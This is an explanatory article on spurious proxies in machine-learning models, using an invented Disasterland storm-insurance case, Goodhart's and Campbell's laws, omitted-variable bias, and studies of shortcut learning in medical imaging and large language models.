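# Spurious proxies in machine-learning models and the incentives to game them

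## What is a spurious proxy, and how can gaming one do harm?

A spurious proxy is a variable that a prediction model uses in place of something unmeasured, and that correlates with the outcome but doesn't affect it. Such proxies matter most where the model's output sets a price or decides who receives a benefit, because people then have a reason to change the proxy, which may be much easier than changing what it stands for. Work on the subject draws on machine learning, economics and causal inference.

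*Responsible AI for Disaster Risk Management* (2021) gives a short example. The Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery (GFDRR) wrote it with the University of Toronto and Deltares, a Dutch research institute. GFDRR is a partnership, managed by the World Bank, that helps developing countries reduce their exposure to natural hazards.

In the imaginary country of Disasterland, a company sells storm insurance and sets its premiums with a machine-learning model of storm damage. The company has no data on roof strength, but it knows whether people cook with gas or electricity. Richer people there typically cook with electricity and have stronger roofs than poorer people, who typically cook with gas. The model ends up using cooking fuel as a proxy for roof strength, and the company is not fully aware of this. Then a large investment firm with many properties notices that its premium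 on a building falls whenever it replaces gas cooking with electric. The firm starts to plan its renovations around this, and its bills shrink a little at each yearly review, although the roofs are no stronger. After some years, the firm pays too little to cover its risk and has spent money on many kitchen renovations that served no useful purpose.

GFDRR invented this scenario. The working group behind the document held seven online meetings in early 2020, with about 17 people at each, and interviewed 14 data scientists. The scenario is therefore an informed guess, by people close to such models, about something that could go wrong, and is not evidence of how often it does.

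The elements of the Disasterland example are ordinary, though. Soden, Wagenaar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning* that insurers use risk models to set disaster premiums, and they criticize their field for too often measuring whatever it has data for instead of what matters most. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes a Microsoft project in India that uses roofing, seen from satellites, as a proxy for low household income and so for vulnerability to typhoons. Disasterland reverses this, using a sign of income in place of missing information about the roof.

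In Disasterland, the insurer collects less than it should expect to pay out, and must absorb the gap or recover it from other customers. The investor gains only the premium saving minus the price of the stoves, so the stoves are a waste overall unless electric cooking is worth having for its own sake. The tenants still live under weak roofs. Once enough weak-roofed buildings have electric stoves, an electric stove becomes poor evidence of a good roof, so the predictions get worse and the insurer starts to misprice households that never tried to influence their premiums.

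### How a stove gets into a storm model

Machine learning means using a program to find patterns in existing data and then applying those patterns to comparable cases. In GFDRR's example, a program can use records of past flood depths and the damage at each depth to produce a model that predicts the damage at a new depth.

For the insurer, this process, called training, would begin with a table of past cases in which each row describes a building. Most columns hold features, which are things the insurer knows about the building, such as its district, age and cooking fuel. One more column holds the target, the quantity the insurer wants to predict, which here is storm damage. In a common form of training, the program starts from a formula with arbitrary weights on the features, compares the formula's predictions with the recorded damage, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats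 this until the errors stop shrinking. The insurer can then enter a new building's features, get a prediction of its damage and set a premium. The decision-maker is whoever uses the prediction to set a price or a benefit, in this case the insurer.

Building a machine-learning model doesn't require anyone to explain why a feature is correlated with damage. An engineer calculating how a building responds to wind, by contrast, needs to know the strength of the roof and has no use for information about the stove. GFDRR draws a similar contrast, explaining that machine-learning models are hard to check because they have no physical basis and rely solely on relationships in the data.

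Cooking fuel in this example is a proxy, a feature that takes the place of something important that nobody measured. It can do so because of wealth, which is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together. Money pays for electric cooking, and separately it pays for a better roof:

cooking fuel ← wealth → roof strength → storm damage

Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. No arrow leaves cooking fuel, so changing the fuel changes nothing else in the line. But knowing a household's cooking fuel still helps predict what its roof is like, so training gives cooking fuel a weight in the model.

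### Accidents of the sample and common causes

Statisticians call a link of this kind spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious links in machine learning, defines them as cases where two variables appear to be related, but either the link is a coincidence or an outside variable confounds them.

The standard example of a proxy created by an accident of the sample is a story about tanks, which *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, retells as a legend. The US military wanted a model that could recognise tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another, and the trained model sorted them by features such as how much blue was in the sky. Tanks and blue skies happened to coincide in those photographs, and the pattern would not hold in a new set taken in all weathers.

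The link in Disasterland is more reliable, though it is not causal. If the insurer surveyed another thousand households, the ones with electric stoves would again tend to have stronger roofs, because wealthier households can afford both. The insurer could test the model on buildings it had kept out of the training data and correctly conclude that it predicts well.

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the usual test for telling causal correlations from spurious ones: a correlation is causal if intervening to change one variable also changes the other. Drought and poor harvests pass this test. The tide and the amount of light at night fail it, since both follow the phase of the moon and moving the water would not brighten the night. Cooking fuel and storm damage fail in the same way. GFDRR more loosely defines a relationship as spurious when the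 variables are "not directly related". That definition is too broad. Rain in the hills and a flooded cellar downstream are connected only indirectly, through the river, but less rain would still mean a drier cellar. For incentives, the important question is whether changing the feature would change the target, however many steps lie between them.

GFDRR makes three claims about such relationships. The first is that machine-learning systems are likely to find them. This follows from how training works, although the document gives no figure for how often it happens. The second is that these relationships are not necessarily incorrect, and that a proxy may be useful where better data is missing. This also seems right. An insurer with no data on roofs would price its policies less accurately if it also ignored cooking fuel, at least until people reacted to the prices.

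The document's remaining claim, that people can misuse these relationships, combines two different dangers. Someone may read the model as advice and propose a nonsensical measure, such as changing the cooking fuel to reduce disaster risk. Or people whose payments depend on the model's output may change their stoves to pay less, knowing that this does nothing to protect against storms. The first danger comes from a mistake about causes and would disappear if everyone understood the model, but a better understanding may well make the second worse, because it doesn't depend on the people who respond being mistaken.

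GFDRR gives a real parallel from search engines, where it says the problem is very common and web developers often build their sites around what they think will raise their ranking. The motive is similar, but rewording a web page takes much less time than refitting a kitchen.

### Gaming, improvement and perverse incentives

Gaming means changing or misreporting a feature to get a better score without changing the target. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that pupils do better when their parents own more books, so the number of books at home should help a school predict who will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know the school uses this number can "buy an attic full of unread books" before it decides. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for methods that are neither dishonest nor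 against the rules, which fits the investor in Disasterland, who really does install the stoves. Others also use the word for misreporting, such as claiming books that do not exist.

Improvement means changing a feature in a way that also changes the target for the better. An owner who strengthens a roof may want a lower premium just as much as one who swaps a stove, but the stronger roof will lose fewer tiles in the next storm.

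Improvement and gaming can be hard to tell apart. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that screens job applicants with a model that gives weight to contributions to open-source projects (public software written by volunteers). Applicants who learn of this contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely happen to contribute more and contributing teaches them nothing. In both cases, the applicants do the same thing and the company sees the same correlation between contributions and skill. The cases differ only in the direction of cause and effect, which the correlation alone does not reveal.

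The labels also reflect a judgment, usually the decision-maker's, and the Disasterland investor might well describe the same behavior as thrift. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve judgment, and cite scholars who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a rule used to judge them.

A perverse incentive is a reward for conduct that defeats, or does not serve, the purpose of the rule that creates it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a paper on how proxies fail, describes a city that wanted fewer rats and paid for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had begun to farm rats for the money. Unlike the city, the insurer in Disasterland wanted only to predict damage, not to change what people did,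 but its lower price for electric cooking is still a reward. Whether anyone changes a feature to get such a reward depends on the manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk the change requires. Adding a shelf of books requires little, while changing a kitchen requires more.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the causal variant

Economists and social scientists described this pattern decades before anyone trained a model to price storm cover. The best-known statement of it comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England around 1970. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that his research had found a stable relationship in Britain between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since interest rates alone should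 then have been enough to control the amount of money. Within about two years the relationship had broken down. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the relationship for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this observation into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that a regular statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording. Here "target" means a goal that people aim at, not the quantity a model predicts. Nobody needed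 to cheat for the British relationship to fail. Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest.

Campbell's law comes closer to describing gaming. The American social scientist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to the test questions.

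Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four groups, by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In two of them, selecting cases with a high value of the proxy is enough to cause failure, either because those high values are partly due to chance or because the old relationship does not hold at the extremes. In the causal group, the failure comes from an intervention by the regulator, the party that uses the measure. In the simplest form, which they call metric manipulation, the regulator changes the measure directly and leaves everything else alone, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without improving what they know. A government that handed out electric stoves to protect people from storms would make this error.

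The investor's conduct belongs in the adversarial group, where someone with different aims does the damage. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when an incentive from the regulator prompts that person to act. The name comes from a supposedly historical story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. The two groups overlap because a person may respond to an incentive by manipulating the metric, as someone does by swapping stoves for a lower premium.

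El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or roughly on how likely very large gaps are. Disasterland looks loosely like the weak form if the stoves merely fail to make any roof safer. It looks more like the strong form if the firm would otherwise have spent the stove money on roofs.

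## Why does a model learn that cooking fuel predicts storm damage?

An example with invented numbers for Disasterland shows how the model comes to give weight to cooking fuel. Suppose the insurer has records for 1,000 homes, 500 poor and 500 rich. Gas is the cooking fuel in 80% of the poor homes and 20% of the rich ones. Roofs are weak in 70% of the poor homes and 20% of the rich ones. Among homes of equal wealth, fuel and roof strength are unrelated, so a poor family with an electric stove is as likely to have a weak roof as a poor family with a gas stove. Storm damage averages 1,000 a year for a home with a weak roof and 200 for a home with a strong one.

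| Household | Cooking fuel | Homes | Homes with weak roofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Gas | 400 | 280 |
| Poor | Electric | 100 | 70 |
| Rich | Gas | 100 | 20 |
| Rich | Electric | 400 | 80 |

The rows add up to 300 weak roofs among the 500 gas homes (60%) and 150 among the 500 electric homes (30%). An insurer that knows only a home's fuel should therefore expect annual losses of 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 200 = 680 for a gas home and 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 200 = 440 for an electric home.

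These predictions have the smallest average squared error possible from fuel alone, and training commonly minimises that error. Without any features, the best a program could do is predict the overall average of 560 for every home. The average squared error, measured against each home's expected loss, would then be 158,400. Using fuel lowers it to 144,000, a reduction of only 9%, but enough for training to give fuel a weight.

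The two predictions correctly show that gas homes lose 240 a year more than electric homes. But a gas home that switched to electricity would lose just as much as before. If the insurer uses these predictions as premiums, the owner would still save 240 a year by switching.

### The formula for an omitted variable

The same number comes out of a general formula. Write P for the proxy, with P = 1 for a gas home and P = 0 for an electric one, and M for the missing variable, with M = 1 for a weak roof and M = 0 for a strong one. Suppose that the true relationship is

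loss = a + b × M + noise

where b is the effect of a weak roof and the noise is unrelated to the cooking fuel. If P is the only feature in a linear model, the weight that minimises the squared error is Cov(P, loss) / Var(P). The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities move together, and the variance, Var, measures how much one quantity varies. Now put the true relationship in place of the loss. The constant a drops out, because it doesn't vary, and the noise drops out because it is unrelated to P. What remains is

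weight on P = b × Cov(P, M) / Var(P)

In Disasterland, b is 1,000 − 200 = 800. Half the homes use gas, so Var(P) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Gas and a weak roof occur together in 30% of homes. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of homes, so the covariance is 0.30 − 0.225 = 0.075. Dividing this by 0.25 gives 0.3, which is also the gap between 60% and 30% in the table. The weight on gas is 800 × 0.3 = 240.

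Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It would also fall under what GFDRR calls "measurement bias", which means choosing the wrong inputs or outputs for a model. One of GFDRR's examples is a storm model that lacks important predictors of damage. The word "bias" can mislead here, because the predictions of 680 and 440 are correct on average for the homes they describe. The bias is in the weight of 240 as an estimate of the stove's own effect on storm damage, which is zero.

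Collecting data on more homes doesn't remove the weight, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of 240 more precise. The weight disappears if roofs stop affecting losses (b = 0) or if rich and poor households start cooking with the same fuels (Cov = 0). If the proxy also has an effect c of its own, the formula becomes c + b × Cov(P, M) / Var(P). If the model has other features, the formula applies to the part of the proxy that those features can't predict. So an insurer with accurate data on wealth would also give fuel no weight, since fuel adds no information about the roof once wealth is known. The insurer would predict a loss of 760 for poor homes and 360 for rich ones.

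### When the roof is in the data

Suppose the insurer now pays for inspections and adds roof strength to the table. The 450 homes with weak roofs, 300 with gas and 150 with electricity, each have an expected loss of 1,000. The 550 homes with strong roofs each have an expected loss of 200, whichever fuel they use. Fuel no longer helps predict a home's loss, so training puts a weight of 800 on a weak roof and zero on gas.

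This works only if the inspections are accurate. Suppose inspectors misjudge one roof in five, at random. They would report weak roofs in 280 gas homes, 240 of which actually have them, and in 190 electric homes, 120 of which do. A report of a weak roof is thus correct 86% of the time in a gas home and 63% of the time in an electric one, which makes the expected losses 886 and 705. Fuel is useful for predicting losses again because it helps indicate whether the inspector made a mistake.

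A linear model trained on these reports would put a weight of about 448 on a reported weak roof and 159 on gas. Gas would therefore keep two thirds of its original weight of 240, even though the model now has data on roof strength. If the inspectors misjudged only one roof in twenty, the weight on gas would be about 50. If they rated roofs by tossing a coin, it would be the full 240. An insurer can therefore collect data on roof strength and still charge customers for the fuel they cook with.

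### Flexible models and the asthma rule

In a linear model, the weight on gas is a single number that anyone can read. More flexible models include neural networks, which pass the features through layers of simple calculations with many weights, and random forests, which average the results of many branching sequences of questions. If fuel were its only feature, a flexible model trained to minimise squared error would also predict 680 and 440, because those are the averages in the data. But if the model had forty features, the influence of fuel could be spread over many weights and vary with the district or the age of the building, so no single number would represent it.

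Such a model can also reconstruct a proxy from other features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions and favoured men. Removing the applicants' names did not solve the problem, because the model could still infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Similarly, if an insurer deleted the fuel column, its model might still infer cooking fuel from household electricity use.

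*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a dangerous example from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.) But another method in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

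Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that followed the model and sent them home would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low.

The longer version of the formula fits this case, with intensive care as the missing variable. Asthma raises the risk of death, so c is positive. Intensive care lowers the risk and is correlated with asthma, so the other term is negative, and it was large enough to reverse the sign. The causal structure differs from Disasterland's, where wealth is a common cause of the stove and the roof, because here the asthma was the reason for the care.

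The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, although Caruana and colleagues infer this from the other models and do not demonstrate it. The researchers could have fixed that rule, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried more about similar rules that nobody had noticed. One such rule might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight and change it.

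Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, and had 46 features, none of which recorded intensive care. They trained a model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for ten pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It also did so for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

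In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer that only wants to forecast deaths under existing care gets the right answer from it, just as the Disasterland insurer correctly expects gas homes to lose 240 more.

### Why an easy feature can win

In these examples, a variable the model needed was missing or poorly measured. But a model may rely on a proxy even when the data contain everything it needs. Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning, and define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions.

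In their simplest demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted the pictures by shape, as people would, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. When the researchers moved the stars and moons elsewhere, the network did no better than guessing.

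Both rules fitted the training pictures, so the pictures did not favour shape. Which rule the network learned depended on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have taken this particular shortcut. They compare the general tendency to take shortcuts with the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". How easily a network learns a rule depends on its design, its training data, the error it minimises and the procedure that adjusts its weights. With a commonly used error measure, for instance, a network tends to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works.

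In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined an "easy" feature as one that needs few straight pieces in a boundary to separate two classes as well as the feature allows. In one experiment, they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these pictures by the digit alone. Scrambling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs had essentially no effect. One of these networks, trained on the photographs alone, could still tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

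In another experiment, Shah and colleagues used synthetic data in which one simple feature could predict the right class 95% of the time and each of several complex features could predict it 100% of the time. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new cases right. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex features and got everything right. The simple feature had made the predictions worse, and trying many different training settings did not fix this.

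Shah and colleagues built these datasets to give simplicity an exact meaning, and only conjecture that the effect extends to other data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They define the term and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much smaller than those in common use.

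The effect would probably be less extreme in Disasterland. Cooking fuel would be the easier feature to learn because it is a simple yes-or-no column, while the evidence about roofs might have to be extracted from aerial photographs. But guessing that gas homes have weak roofs and electric homes have strong ones is right for only 650 of the 1,000 homes, which leaves 35% wrong. In the experiment on synthetic data, the simple feature left just 5% of cases wrong, so there was much less error for further training to remove. A network with both fuel and photographs would more likely learn something from each, and keeping some weight on fuel would help its predictions wherever the photographs left the roof in doubt.

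### Why a good test score does not reveal it

Developers can test a model on cases kept out of training to check whether it has merely memorised its training cases. They normally create the two groups by splitting one dataset at random, so a proxy like cooking fuel predicts storm damage equally well in both, and the test can't reveal the problem.

A sample from elsewhere could expose the problem. Suppose a neighbouring province has the same mix of roofs, but a state company has supplied every kitchen with gas. The average loss there would be 560, and the model would predict 680 for every home.

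Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, found this kind of gap in medicine. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

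Even the first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the network did better on the pooled patients than on either group alone. Its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

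The hospital was also easy to recognise. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right, and which often looked different at different hospitals. Most other parts of the image were informative too. The structure resembles that of the stove and the roof:

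metal token ← hospital → share of patients with pneumonia

A network that could recognise the hospital might not use it to predict pneumonia. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, each split evenly between the two hospital systems. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, varied only how the cases were divided between the systems, and trained a network on each group.

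| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from the same two systems | AUC on Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about equally well at the familiar hospitals and in Indiana. The more the rates differed, the better the network did at the familiar hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the design changed little besides the rates. A developer who saw only the held-out results from the familiar hospitals would have chosen the network that did worst in Indiana.

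The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images were positive for pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on one hospital system did not perform significantly worse in Indiana than on images from that system, although they did perform worse at the other large system. Zech and colleagues could not fully establish why the pneumonia rates differed so much. Mount Sinai had many inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its cases were labeled positive more readily.

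A model can learn a spurious proxy even from a single hospital's data. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, partly because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% in the emergency ones, so the make of the scanner was a usable proxy for pneumonia. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. That model predicted better on images from outside hospitals than a standard one did.

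### Shortcuts in large models

The pneumonia networks were small by later standards, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still find shortcuts in large models. Geirhos and colleagues had doubted in 2020 that larger models and far more data would solve the problem, because many shortcuts reflect regularities in the world, such as cows standing on grass, that remain in a bigger dataset.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on medical questions that come with images. They selected 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the images and 38% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67% and 37%. The older GPT-4o got only 3% right without the images because it often refused to answer, which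 was arguably the best response.

Some success without an image need not be a fault, since a doctor who had to guess would also favour common diagnoses. Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answers with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier for anyone who understands it. GPT-5's score rose to 91% with the images but fell to 20%, the level of guessing, without them. Its earlier success without images had apparently come from associations with the familiar set of answers, or from having memorised the questions, many of which are public.

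They also changed the images in 40 questions so that a formerly wrong answer became the right one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, though Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Newer models did better than older ones even in the stricter tests, but only modestly. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exact percentages reflect the models of 2025.

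*Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that a model took first place on a standard test of questions about chest X-rays without access to any of the X-rays. Leading models also readily described images that nobody had given them, including signs of disease. When told outright to guess without an image, the models scored markedly lower. A model's use of clues other than the image can therefore depend on how the question is worded, which makes it harder to measure.

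Shortcuts can also affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions using web search and a program for running code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it isn't. In one version, they put a label resembling a web-index reference before every factual question. They then added the same label to school-level mathematics problems from another collection. The model searched the web on 40.1% of these problems, compared with 0.9% without the label. A model trained without the label searched on 1.5% of the labelled problems.

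The useless searches had little effect on accuracy. The model solved 83.0% of the problems with the label and 84.4% without it, so a test that scored only the answers would hardly have revealed the searches. Accuracy fell more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, when the cue was an instruction about how to format the answer.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the formatting instruction matched factual questions in training. On harder mathematics problems, the instruction raised the search rate by about 12 percentage points when the match was 80%, and had no effect when it was 70%. The model formed these associations only with the search tool, which it had learned to use well. Cues that suggested programming had little effect on its use of code, and its mathematics had hardly improved during training. They conclude that a model may become more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at using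 a tool. They tested only one fairly small model, with 7 billion weights, and trained it once under each condition, so neither the threshold nor the link with skill is well established.

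## When is a proxy worth using although it causes nothing?

The weight of 240 on gas in the Disasterland insurer's model works for prediction but is wrong as an estimate of a stove's effect, so it is a fault only if someone wants to know that effect.

### Predicting damage and predicting what a new stove would do

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses two decisions about rain to distinguish prediction from causation. A person who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, so a good forecast is enough. A government that faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing makes it rain, which a forecast doesn't show.

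They also put this as a formula. Write Y for the outcome, such as rain, X for the decision, and π for the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is what the decision X is worth if the outcome Y stays as it is. An umbrella is worth more the harder it rains, so computing this term requires predicting Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X is the decision's causal effect on the outcome. It is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. For a rain dance, Kleinberg and colleagues set ∂π/∂X to zero, because the dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain.

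Setting a premium is like carrying the umbrella. The premium has no effect on the wind, so the insurer needs predictions with small errors, but the model's weights don't have to be causal effects. Buying electric stoves for the 400 poor gas homes in Disasterland would be more like the rain dance. If a government mistook the weight on gas for a causal effect, it would expect the stoves to prevent 400 × 240 = 96,000 of damage a year, but they would prevent none.

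Kleinberg and colleagues try the idea on hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. An operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is futile for a patient who dies within the year. The researchers took 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010 and trained a model on two thirds of them, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims. They then ranked the other patients by their predicted risk of dying between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, but 43.5% of the riskiest 1% did. (The article's text gives 56%, but the lower figure, from its table, fits better with the statement that this group accounted for a tenth of the futile operations.)

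In a simulation, the researchers gave the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients at moderate risk. Across Medicare, this would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. When choosing whose surgery to postpone, it doesn't matter whether something in a patient's record shortens life or is only correlated with frailty.

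This still requires the causal assumption that the riskiest patients are not also the ones whom a new joint would help most. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this as well as they could, and found that doctor's visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

Wagenaar, Curran and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Invited perspectives* that decisions such as whether to build a dam typically call for models of the physical process. A machine-learning model can predict a river's flow from the rain upstream faster than a simulation of the water can, but the planner needs to know how the river will behave with the dam in place, and no records of that exist. Even a model that uses only causal features, and so no spurious proxies, can fail once someone alters the system. Rain upstream causes high water, but a dam changes how much high water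 a given amount of rain causes. If engineers had dammed many similar rivers and kept records, however, a model could learn from those.

### Roofs and wealth in a typhoon model

The Red Cross has a real model that resembles the Disasterland insurer's. In 2016, a Netherlands Red Cross data team called 510 began working with the Philippine and German Red Cross on a model to predict how many houses a typhoon will destroy in each municipality. Since 2019 it has been the trigger for early action in the Philippines, such as handing out kits for strengthening houses before a typhoon arrives. Its 36 features covered wind, rain, terrain and poverty. Unlike the insurer, the Red Cross also had data on roofs, and the features included nine counts of houses, one for each combination of a strong, light or salvaged roof with strong, light or salvaged walls.

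Kooshki Forooshani, van den Homberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a global impact-based forecasting model for tropical cyclones*, built a version for countries without such counts. They used records of 39 typhoons that hit the Philippines between 2006 and 2020. Their local version had 31 features, after they removed five that nearly duplicated others. They then kept only the 12 with worldwide data, which excluded all nine counts of roofs and walls, as well as the local poverty rate and hazard maps. They also replaced municipalities with a grid of cells about 11 kilometres wide and added six features with worldwide coverage. One was a relative wealth index, which estimates how well off an area is compared with the rest of its country. The final version first sorts places by whether they are likely to lose more than 10% of their houses, then uses a separate model for those above that line.

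The errors below are root mean squared errors, in percentage points of houses destroyed. Each is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

| Version | Features | Roof and wall counts | Wealth index | Error overall | Error where 10–50% of houses fell | Error where over 50% fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities, local data | 31 | Yes | No | 4.42 | 13.47 | 27.93 |
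| Municipalities, worldwide data | 12 | No | No | 4.77 | 14.58 | 30.54 |
| Grid, worldwide data | 12 | No | No | 4.82 | 14.27 | 33.51 |
| Grid, more worldwide data | 18 | No | Yes | 4.71 | 14.02 | 31.62 |
| Grid, two stages | 18 | No | Yes | 4.73 | 12.48 | 31.67 |
| Same average for every municipality | 0 | No | No | 8.03 | 24.81 | 60.88 |

Removing the roof counts and 10 other local features raised the overall error from 4.42 to 4.77, about 8%. That increase is only slightly larger than the standard deviations of the errors, which were about 0.3 over 20 random splits of the data. Adding the wealth index and five other features lowered the error on the grid by even less, from 4.82 to 4.71.

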